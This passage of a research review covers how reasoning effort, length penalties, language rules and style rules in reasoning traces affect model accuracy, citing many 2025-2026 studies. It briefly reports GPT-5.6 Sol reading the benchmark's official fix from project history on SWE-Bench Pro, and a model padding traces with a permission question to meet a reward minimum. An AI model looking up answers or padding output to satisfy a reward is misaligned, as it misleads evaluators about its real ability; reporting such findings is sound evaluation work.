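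These results don't measure the length penalty's overall effect on accuracy, because even effort 100 carries some penalty and the report has no unpenalised version for comparison. The curve is less smooth for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools. In tests with three programs for running agents, accuracy rose overall with effort but levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings.

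Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) independently tested effort settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks (85%) at high effort and 73 (82%) at the next level up, extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.58, so the drop could easily be chance. In four repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals also occurred about as often as expected by chance. Extra high effort clearly cost more, at 2.5 times as much as low effort on tasks the model solved at every level.

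Some of the apparent benefit of high effort comes from looking up answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Scores from the original benchmark would therefore overstate how much lowering the effort setting harms the model's reasoning.

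Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call processes the task's growing history, so running without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

More effort can lower accuracy under a hard cut-off. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave ten models computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Moving from low to high effort helped five models and made no significant difference to four, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Its reasoning kept looping, and it hit the step limit in 91.9% of its failed attempts.

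Effort level is also a poor guide to length. *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* gave several models the same short request for an image. GPT-6 Astra wrote 1,906 tokens at low effort and 12,638 at max, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 2,312 at low, 2,302 at medium and 2,486 at high. These are single runs, but on this prompt Terra used only 174 fewer tokens at low effort than at high.

Newer models can use fewer tokens and still score higher. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, reports that Astra at max effort used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort on the company's coding index and scored 2 points higher. Because this compares two different models, it doesn't mean that a developer could cut Sol's reasoning by two thirds without losing accuracy.

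### Is shorter reasoning free?

Training for brevity barely lowers accuracy on easy questions, at least in percentage points. After staged training, QwQ-32B lost 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on AIME. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because the model made few errors on MATH-500 to begin with. Its error rate rose by between a quarter and a third on both benchmarks, from 4.9% to 6.2% on MATH-500 and from 21.2% to 27.5% on AIME. That increase matters to a developer who cares about rare errors on easy questions.

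Hou and colleagues infer from their budget-forcing tests that training removes more of the reasoning on easier problems. The average lengths without budget forcing barely support this. Training cut R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's output by 65% on MATH-500 and 64% on the harder AIME. The reduction was slightly larger on MATH-500 for QwQ-32B and on AIME for DeepScaleR.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that reasoning length in Qwen3 models affected accuracy mainly on questions that the model got right in more than a quarter but no more than three quarters of its attempts. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. According to the same paper, simple length rewards can instead produce longer, repetitive outputs. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports better accuracy from training that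 shortens reasoning on easy problems and lengthens it on hard ones. If so, training a model to reason briefly on every problem isn't the best way to improve accuracy.

There is less evidence from tasks outside the training set. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model only on maths, then tested it on GPQA, LSAT (law school admission test) questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On GPQA and the LSAT questions, accuracy rose with the token budget much as it did in maths, and matched that of the version without length instructions at similar lengths. The budget mattered less on MMLU, probably because recalling a fact takes little reasoning.

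Control over length transferred less well. The average output was within about 3% of the target on maths but missed it by 20% to 40% on the three other tests. Even the 3% understates the typical error, because outputs that are too long and too short cancel out in an average. The other tests are all multiple choice, so they can't show what happens to a long proof or a large program.

Training for brevity mostly removes hesitation and checking. Hou and colleagues counted words typical of different kinds of reasoning in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's outputs. Per 1,000 tokens, hesitation and self-correction words became much rarer after training, verification words slightly rarer, and calculation words slightly more common. The outputs were also far shorter, so the total number of checks must have fallen a good deal. Aggarwal and Welleck found a similar pattern. Their model used self-correction and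 verification words at about twice the rate in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones.

Some of those checks are probably worth keeping, because Wang and Reid found them more often in successful outputs. But many checks don't change the result. In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 verification steps at its lowest effort and 12.3 at its highest on tasks it passed at both settings. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort confirmed that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's own test, which the low-effort run passed.

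A penalty on total length applies equally to useful and redundant checks. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore sets the penalty for each chunk of reasoning according to its function. It also describes an earlier method, REA-RL, that rewards useful reflection during training for brevity.

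## Fixing the language of the reasoning

Most reasoning models reason best in English or Chinese. Forcing them into another language usually lowers accuracy on hard problems, sometimes by more than 10 points, even though a language rule doesn't limit how much a model can write and a model could in principle take the same steps in Hindi as in English. Forcing models back into English can raise accuracy. Developers still want language rules because users can't check reasoning in a language they don't read.

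### Why models drift to English or Chinese

When a question is in French or Hindi, a reasoning model often reasons partly in English or Chinese and then answers in the language of the question. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that models mixed languages more on harder problems, and more in science and maths than in other subjects.

One likely cause of language mixing is the training data. DeepSeek made several smaller reasoning models by distillation, training existing models on text written by R1. Wang and colleagues compared three of these with the original models. All three mixed languages more after distillation, especially when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. DeepSeek hasn't said which languages the training text was in, but mostly English and Chinese text would explain the result.

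Reinforcement learning probably contributes too, because it usually rewards a correct final answer whatever language the trace is in. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested models on a Chinese version of MATH-500. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, switched languages on 77.4% of the problems, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and family. On the English version, QwQ switched on only 0.6%. Li and colleagues also found that a small model mixed languages more as its training went on. Its mixed answers scored better than its single-language answers to the same questions, so training reinforced the mixing.

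The results for DeepSeek's own models are less consistent. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning but no reward for sticking to one language. The model switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (8.4%), which had no such reinforcement learning, and less than R1 (27.1%), which did have a language reward. DeepSeek had described R1-Zero as mixing languages more than R1. Li and colleagues suspect their results differ from DeepSeek's because they always picked the most probable token.

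Some of the switches look useful. In a Chinese trace, QwQ wrote "undefined" in English for division by zero. The English word is one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it switched completely to English after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

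The preference for English also seems to exist inside the models. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the numbers in each layer into the token that layer would predict. When the 70-billion-parameter distillation of R1 worked on Hindi puzzles, most layers favoured tokens in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model reasons in English and translates at the end.

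### Four ways to set the language

- The developer can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please always think in German."
- The software can write the first words of the trace itself. Right after the marker that opens the trace, it inserts a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", written in French. A French opening makes a French continuation more likely. This only works if the developer can write into the trace.
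- A mask can block every token from other scripts. It can keep a model to Chinese characters or the Latin alphabet, but not to French.
- Training can use example traces in the target language, a reward for writing in it, or both.

### What happens when the prompt names a language

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, built a benchmark called XReasoning from AIME problems, GPQA questions and easy word problems, in 11 languages. They asked models to reason in each of the languages, whatever the language of the question. The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation obeyed some requests and almost completely ignored others. These figures are for the 60 AIME problems, averaged over all question languages:

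| Requested language | Traces in that language | Most common alternative |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99% | |
| Russian | 96% | |
| Chinese | 92% | |
| German | 40% | English |
| Japanese | 5% | Chinese |
| French | 4% | English |
| Swahili | 3% | English |

A shortage of training text can't fully explain this pattern. The internet has far more French than Telugu, yet when asked to reason in the language of the question, the model did so on 97% of Telugu questions and 3% of French ones. The model may drift more easily from languages that share an alphabet with English or characters with Chinese. That would fit the results for French, Swahili and Japanese, but not for German, in which the model reasoned on 96% of German questions.

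Qi and colleagues report that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 also reasoned in English when they asked for French. It may still follow instructions to reason in other languages. If it resembles its distillation, it could get a perfect score on a benchmark that asks for Russian and close to zero on one that asks for French.

Whether a model reasons in the requested language also seems to depend on the wording and the type of question. When Qi and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter distillation AIME problems in Bengali and asked it to reason in Bengali, 98% of its traces were in Bengali. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked the same model to reason in Bengali on general-knowledge questions, and only 17% of the sentences in its traces were in Bengali. A single score for how often a model follows language instructions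 therefore means little unless the languages and tasks are also reported.

Here too, the language of the answer is a poor guide to the language of the trace. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) notes that models follow a language instruction far more reliably in the final answer than in the reasoning before it. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore scores trace language, answer language and accuracy separately.

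### Writing the first words of the trace

Inserting an opening sentence works much better than asking. The table shows the results on AIME for all six models that Qi and colleagues tested, first with an instruction alone and then with the opening sentence:

| Model | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
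| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

Accuracy also fell for every model on GPQA, by 13.8 points for Skywork-OR1 32B. The changes were smaller on the easy word problems, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 1.5 points. That model had already used the requested language in 94% of those traces, so the opening sentence could change the language of only a few.

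The averages understate how much accuracy falls when a trace changes language. On AIME, the opening sentence raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's share of matching traces by 51.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points. If the sentence had no effect on traces that would have matched anyway, accuracy fell by about 16 points on the traces that changed language. For Skywork-OR1 32B, the same calculation gives a drop of about 24 points.

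However, the averages include combinations that few users would want, such as a Telugu question with Swahili reasoning. So they are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a French speaker would lose if the model reasoned in French about a French question.

The loss shrinks as models get larger, as Qi and colleagues conclude, but only as a share of the models' original accuracy. On AIME, the smallest R1 distillation lost 44% of its correct answers and the largest lost 33%, but the largest lost four times as many percentage points.

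Zhao and colleagues found a clearer effect of size on easier material. They used MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 15 languages, and always asked for reasoning in the language of the question. Averaging their accuracies over the languages gives:

| Model | Instruction only | Opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39% | 36% |
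| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69% | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 63% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69% | 71% |

The three largest models lost almost no accuracy on average. For French, the opening sentence raised the share of French in the 70-billion-parameter model's traces from 10% to 93%, and accuracy went from 76% to 78%. Recall questions like these require less reasoning, so reasoning in a language the model knows less well does less harm to accuracy.

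Some of the accuracy losses in small models don't reflect worse reasoning. With the opening sentence inserted, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 4% in Swahili, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its outputs presumably contained no readable answer. The sentence may also do some harm by itself. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on English questions fell from 77% to 71% with it, even though the model reasoned in English both times.

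### Blocking other scripts

Li and colleagues used a mask to keep QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English in its reasoning about Chinese questions. On the Chinese version of MATH-500, accuracy fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.0017). On fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, the same mask raised accuracy. They suggest that switching to English had lowered its accuracy on these questions because the model had seen such questions mostly in Chinese.

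The loss on MATH-500 shows that this mask hurt accuracy, but it doesn't show that reasoning in Chinese did. If the model is about to write "undefined", the mask pushes it into a less likely continuation, and masks can distort outputs this way in any language.

Li and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help. Using its predictions to decide when to switch raised accuracy by 2.92 points. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence that some switches are useful.

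Wang and colleagues imposed scripts on questions in six languages. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The mask covered only the trace, so the model could still answer in any script. Han script means Chinese characters. These are averages for three R1 distillations with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters:

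| Question language | No mask | Own script | Latin only | Han only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

The same kind of constraint raised accuracy by 24 points or lowered it by 30, depending on the script. Wang and colleagues summarise the results by saying that Latin or Han script helps languages that use neither. Latin script helped in all three languages. Han script didn't help Japanese on average, because losses for two models offset the gain for the 70-billion-parameter model.

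Part of the benefit probably comes from more traces reaching an answer. Without a mask, about a quarter of the 70-billion-parameter model's traces on Hindi puzzles never reached one. If all of those had become correct, accuracy would have risen from 33% to 59%, but with the Latin mask it reached 71%. The mask must therefore have improved some of the reasoning too.

Individual results in this experiment vary a lot. On Arabic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 37% when limited to Arabic script and 45% when limited to Han, but 81% when it could use both. No simple theory of which scripts the model prefers would predict this, so any single result is weak evidence.

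The French row can't show how well the models reason in French, because they were free to reason in English under the Latin mask.

### Rewarding one language during training

DeepSeek trained R1 with a language-consistency reward, which favours traces that don't mix languages. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both note that this reduced accuracy, but neither group says by how much. R1 still mixes languages, at a rate of 27.1% on Chinese MATH-500. However, Wang and colleagues also cite a study of logic puzzles in which answers without mixing were more accurate. That could simply be because models mix more on harder problems.

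Training a model on a small number of examples changes the language of its trace but lowers its accuracy. Qi and colleagues took maths solutions written by R1, had GPT-4o-mini translate them into Japanese, Thai and Telugu, and trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 of them per language. The share of traces in the requested language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on every test. Training on 250 examples recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

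Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, used far more data. They translated over 2.5 million English reasoning examples into German, French, Italian and Spanish and trained two models on them, separately for each language. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 maths problems, with a reward for correct answers and for staying in the target language. The final models reasoned entirely in that language. Their average accuracy on three maths and science tests was:

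| Model and language | Original, reasoning in English | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, German | 61.6% | 50.9% | 61.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Italian | 62.2% | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B, Spanish | 60.8% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B, French | 59.7% | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, German | 61.3% | 33.7% | 57.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, Italian | 61.3% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
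| OpenThinker3-7B, Spanish | 69.2% | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, French | 67.3% | 33.6% | 52.0% |

Gurgurov and colleagues report that, on average across their six tests, the models matched or beat their English reasoning in two of the four languages, German and Italian. Three of those tests cover reading and general knowledge. On maths and science, the larger model stayed below its original accuracy in every language, by 4 points in German, 3 in Italian, 15 in French and 21 in Spanish.

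Even where the retrained models match the original models' accuracy, fixing the language probably still reduces accuracy, because the original models hadn't had this round of reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline would be the same models after the same training with English traces.

### An 8-billion-parameter model that reasons in Japanese

The four languages in *ReasonXL* are close relatives or neighbours of English. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tried Japanese. The starting point was Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B that had had further pretraining on a large amount of Japanese text. Jinnai trained it in three stages:

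1. The model learned the format from English traces that another model had translated into Japanese. Jinnai stopped this stage early so that the model wouldn't simply imitate translated English.
2. Reinforcement learning gave partial credit for using the right format, for reasoning in Japanese and for answering correctly.
3. A stricter reward then required both precise formatting and a correct answer.

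Training gave partial credit because the model was at first too weak to earn the strict reward, so the strict reward alone would have left nothing to reinforce.

The finished model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the question and instructions were in English. The measure was lenient, since a trace counted as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese script. But the sample traces Jinnai prints are entirely in Japanese.

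The Japanese pretraining seems to have been essential. With it, traces were fully Japanese after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When Jinnai gave the original Qwen-3-8B the same first stage and the same partial-credit reward, only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the count was the same after 15,000. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and the original model almost never reasoned in Japanese unless the task called for it.

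CAT-Thinking was competitive with the English-reasoning models on most of the English maths, science and coding tests, but did worse on the Japanese versions of GPQA and of PolyMath, a multilingual maths benchmark. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training questions were in English. The overall verdict is that reasoning in Japanese isn't yet worthwhile for raw capability.

Jinnai penalised CAT-Thinking during training for exceeding 4,096 tokens, and capped all models at that length in most tests. On one biology question that both models got right, CAT-Thinking's Japanese trace had 1,646 characters, while Qwen-3-8B's English trace had 11,963. The real difference is smaller because Japanese fits more meaning into each character, but the cap would still cut off the English model more often on hard problems. CAT-Thinking's competitive scores may therefore partly reflect truncation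 of the English traces, and reasoning in Japanese could reduce accuracy more than the scores show.

Reasoning in Japanese didn't help with Japanese culture either. CAT-Thinking scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements from Japan, against 88.3% for the Swallow model it came from, and 85.8% against 97.9% on a test of cultural bias. This seems to conflict with earlier work described in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, in which reasoning in the language of the question hurt performance on hard reasoning tasks but helped on culturally specific ones. But CAT-Thinking also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so its training, which was mostly on maths, coding and logic, may just have made it worse at social judgement in general.

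In 84.8% of CAT-Thinking's traces, the reasoning began with a question about whether the model was permitted to solve this type of problem. Jinnai guesses that this happened because an early reward required at least 10 tokens of reasoning, and the question was an easy way to reach that minimum.

### Why accuracy falls

The best-supported explanation is that models have seen too little reasoning in most languages. This would explain why Japanese pretraining is needed and why English traces help with Hindi questions. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) rules out one alternative, that models simply misunderstand non-English questions. When the question stayed in English and only the language of the trace changed, accuracy on PolyMath still fell substantially.

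Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning traces by swapping them between languages. On grade-school problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 40% right when it was given the question in Chinese with the trace it had written for the Telugu version. It got 87% right when it was given the question in Telugu with the trace it had written for the Chinese version. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so these figures mostly reflect how often the reasoning had already gone wrong in Telugu.

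Bad reasoning is only part of the problem. When the researchers translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English, accuracy usually rose, although the content was the same. The model seems to have trouble both writing and reading its own reasoning in these languages.

Token counts are a second possible cause. Models split text in less common languages into more tokens, so the same reasoning reaches a token limit sooner. For the European languages in *ReasonXL*, this effect is too small to matter much. The translated questions took 12% to 17% more tokens than the English ones, but the translated traces were 5% to 7% shorter, possibly because the translating model condensed them. If so, the condensing could have contributed to the losses after training on the examples.

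The effect could be larger for languages such as Telugu. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would separate the effect of question length from that of trace length, with three fixed token budgets for the reasoning. There were no results as of October 2026.

The third explanation is that a single-language rule stops models from switching languages when switching would help. Li and colleagues' classifier supports this to some extent, but only 4.3% of the tokens in QwQ's Chinese answers were in another language. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, letting models mix Latin and Han script was no better than Latin alone for any of the three languages that use neither script. On Japanese questions, mixing was worse, at 45% against 53% for Latin alone. Those models benefited from access to a language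 they reason well in, rather than from the freedom to mix.

If weak reasoning in other languages is the main cause, stronger models should lose less accuracy. Results on the knights-and-knaves puzzles hint at this. Without a mask, the full R1 scored between 81% and 100% in all six languages at every level of difficulty, while its 70-billion-parameter distillation averaged 81% in English and 34% in Arabic. But R1 could reason in any language in that test. The experiments that imposed a language and measured accuracy used models with at most 70 billion parameters, so how much the largest current models would lose is still unknown.

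## Style rules inside the reasoning trace, and how often models obey them

Reasoning models follow some language instructions quite reliably, but they almost never follow other rules about how to write the trace, such as using only capital letters. Testing these other rules on an ordinary model therefore shows little about how they affect accuracy. Training can make a model obey nearly every time, but the training itself can also reduce accuracy, and researchers have rarely separated that effect from the effect of the rule. The evidence is better for training models to write steps that others can follow, which has reduced accuracy by anywhere from about 1 point to 20 or more.

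### Six rules and six models

*ReasonIF*, the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, pairs each of 300 questions with one of six rules. The questions come from five existing sets, ranging from grade-school maths to AIME and GPQA. Depending on the rule, the model must reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed phrase such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI", wrap the reasoning in JSON, use only capitals, or avoid commas. Software checks whether each output complies. Each model answered every question twice, once with the rule applied to its trace and once with it applied to reasoning in its visible output.

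On average, the six open models followed the style rule in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of visible outputs. Qwen3-235B had the highest rates, at 25.0% and 78.7%. No model wrote a trace in JSON or in capitals. GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule 75% of the time in its visible output, so it can write reasoning that way. Kwon and colleagues suggest that models rarely follow the rule in traces because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, largely regardless of how the trace is written.

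Better prompting helped only a little. Telling three models exactly which markers enclose the trace made no significant difference to compliance. Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and asking the question again raised average compliance by about 17 points, but every model stayed below 45%. The gain was largest for the word limit, partly because models often write shorter traces on a second attempt.

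Word-limit scores are hard to compare between models. According to the paper's appendix, the benchmark's word limits come from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually writes the shortest traces of the six models. It would meet those limits about 20% of the time without being asked, and the other models would do so less often.

Kwon and colleagues also checked whether models comply less on harder questions because those questions lead to longer traces, which give more chances to break a rule. After they adjusted for length, the correlation between accuracy and compliance fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but stayed at 0.6 or higher for the other four models. Each correlation is calculated from only five sets of questions, so the adjusted figures are weak evidence about the role of length.

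### Why an ignored rule looks harmless

If a model never follows an instruction to reason only in capitals, its traces are in ordinary prose with or without the instruction. Comparing its accuracy under the two prompts therefore measures only the effect of the added sentence, not the effect of reasoning in capitals. *ReasonIF* doesn't report accuracy without a rule, so it doesn't allow even this comparison.

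When models obey a style rule only some of the time, the measured drop in accuracy is also smaller than it would be if they always obeyed. The gap is larger if they obey mostly on easy questions, where following the rule may do little harm.

### Training a model to obey

To raise compliance, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer a separate set of prompts, then rewrote its traces to follow the rules. Simple programs handled capitals, commas, JSON and the closing phrase, while GPT-4o rewrote traces for the language and length rules. They then trained the model on the results:

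| Training examples | Traces that follow the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 953 | 44% | 68% |

On 300 questions, these drops mean roughly 12 and 27 fewer correct answers. The smaller drop could easily be due to chance, but the larger one is hard to attribute to chance.

Kwon and colleagues blame the training data. Its prompts came from a different source than the test questions, so the model may have become worse at the kind of problem tested, and longer training may have made it overfit. Alternatively, following the rules may make the model reason worse.

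Accuracy had fallen by 4 points when compliance had risen by 16, and by 9 points when compliance had risen by 33. If following the rules explained the whole loss, accuracy would have dropped by 25 to 27 points on the traces that began to comply. A drop that large is possible for a tight word limit but hard to believe for a ban on commas, so the training itself probably caused some of the loss. The rewritten examples may have contributed, because the researchers cut off any trace that was still too long after GPT-4o had shortened it, which could teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem.

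Two more runs would separate the explanations. The researchers would need to test the model before and after training with no rule in the prompt:

$$\text{total loss} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{before, no rule}} - A_{\text{after, no rule}})}_{\text{damage from training}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{after, no rule}} - A_{\text{after, rule}})}_{\text{cost of the rule}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy. The rule would not be lowering accuracy if the trained model still scored 68% without it, whereas a return to 77% would mean that training had not lowered accuracy.

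### Testing the trained model without the rule

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, ran the first half of this control on Qwen3-32B. Their training method changes as little of the trace as possible:

1. The model writes a trace, and an editor (a program or GPT-5) finds the first place where it breaks the rule.
2. The editor replaces a few words there, and the model continues from the corrected text.
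3. These steps repeat until the whole trace complies. The researchers discard traces that still break the rule after ten corrections.
4. The model trains on the corrected tokens, on average fewer than two per correction. A penalty keeps the rest of its writing close to the original model's.

In one version the corrections come from a fixed set of traces, and in the other the model keeps producing new traces as it trains. The researchers compared both with more common methods, then measured accuracy with the rule removed from the prompt. The olympiad problems are 400 questions that no method used in training:

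| Training method | Follows the rule | *ReasonIF* questions, no rule | Olympiad problems, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 96% | 61% |
| Imitate GPT-5's full outputs | 92% | 94% | 43% |
| Imitate its own corrected traces in full | 40% | 97% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning for compliance | 64% | 91% | 60% |
| Corrections only, fixed set | 87% | 95% | 57% |
| Corrections only, new traces | 97% | 95% | 59% |

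Training the model to imitate GPT-5 lowered its score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. The prompt contained no rule, so the loss must have come from training. This makes Kwon and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although their examples were rewritten from the model's own traces, not taken from another model. The same training lowered the score by only 2 points on the *ReasonIF* questions, which were already easy for the original model, so a control that used only those questions would have missed most of the loss.

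Training on corrections alone shows that a model can learn to comply without losing much of its ability. But Yakovleva and colleagues don't report accuracy with the rule in force, so the rule's effect on accuracy is unknown. That effect probably matters most for the word limit. The original model never met the limit on these questions, while the version trained on new traces met it 99% of the time. In those traces, the editor ended the reasoning at the limit and started the answer, which is likely to reduce accuracy on any problem that needs more steps.

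Compliance with the JSON rule stayed at 0% after reinforcement learning. The original model never produced a JSON trace, so there was nothing to reward. Jinnai's attempt to get the original Qwen-3-8B to reason in Japanese failed for the same reason.

### Rules and maths problems together

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced the *MathIF* benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* and reported accuracy with and without rules. The benchmark has 420 maths problems, each with one to three rules about the response, such as avoiding commas, using exactly three bullet points, or ending with "Any other questions?". Of the 23 models they tested, the best followed all the rules on only 50.7% of problems.

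Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models when the prompt included rules, and the average loss was 9.4 points. These five models show how much the loss varied:

| Model | Follows every rule | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | 73% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 43% | 71% | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41% | 71% | 54% |
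| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15% | 65% | 68% |

Qwen3-32B lost 3 points of accuracy and two of the R1 distillations lost 14 and 17, though all three models followed the rules about equally often, so how often a model complies can't explain how much accuracy it loses. All six R1 distillations did badly, losing 18 points on average, compared with 6 for the other models. Fu and colleagues suspect that models trained only to imitate long reasoning cope worse with added rules than models that also had reinforcement learning. However, s1-32B also learned only by imitation and lost just 2 points.

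Some of the loss in accuracy may come from scoring. An answer had to match the key exactly to count as correct, and a rule such as wrapping the whole response in quotation marks could make the answer harder to extract. Fu and colleagues broke the losses down for four models, and in these the relative drop was larger on easy GSM8K problems than on AIME. If the rules mainly disrupted difficult reasoning, the drop would probably be larger on AIME.

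Fu and colleagues argue that solving problems and following rules interfere with each other. Part of their evidence is that, in four of the weaker models, outputs that were both correct and compliant were rarer than outputs that were only one or the other. But this would happen even without interference. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36% of the problems and followed all the rules on 22%. If correctness and compliance were independent, 8% of outputs would be both, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant.

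Their experiments are more convincing. When the model was about to end its trace, the researchers added "Wait" and repeated the rules. This raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. Adding "Wait" alone would show how much of the loss came from the interruption rather than the rules. Training had the opposite effect. Teaching Qwen2.5-7B to reason, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, raised its average maths accuracy from 14% to 33% but lowered its compliance from 16% to 8%.

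### Reasoning can make the visible output less compliant

The same conflict appears outside maths. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used IFEval, a set of 541 mostly writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as a minimum word count. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The difference was much smaller for models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

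Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual requests, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but missed a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one. Attention to the words of the rules was also lower when models wrote an answer after reasoning. Some of that drop is expected because attention weights add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each word. But in the one small model they analysed in detail, the drop was larger when reasoning had reduced compliance, which suggests that reasoning can draw attention away from the rules.

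Fu and colleagues found that compliance was lower in longer traces, while Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between length and compliance. The different tasks may explain this, since a long trace in maths often means a hard problem.

A rule about the trace can also improve the visible output. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to draft an answer in its trace, review the draft against the user's requirements, and fix any failures. On IFEval prompts with a single rule of a type seen in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. Compliance didn't improve on other types of rule. The model usually failed at the review step, noticing and revising only 18% of the drafts that broke a rule.

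### Steps that others can follow

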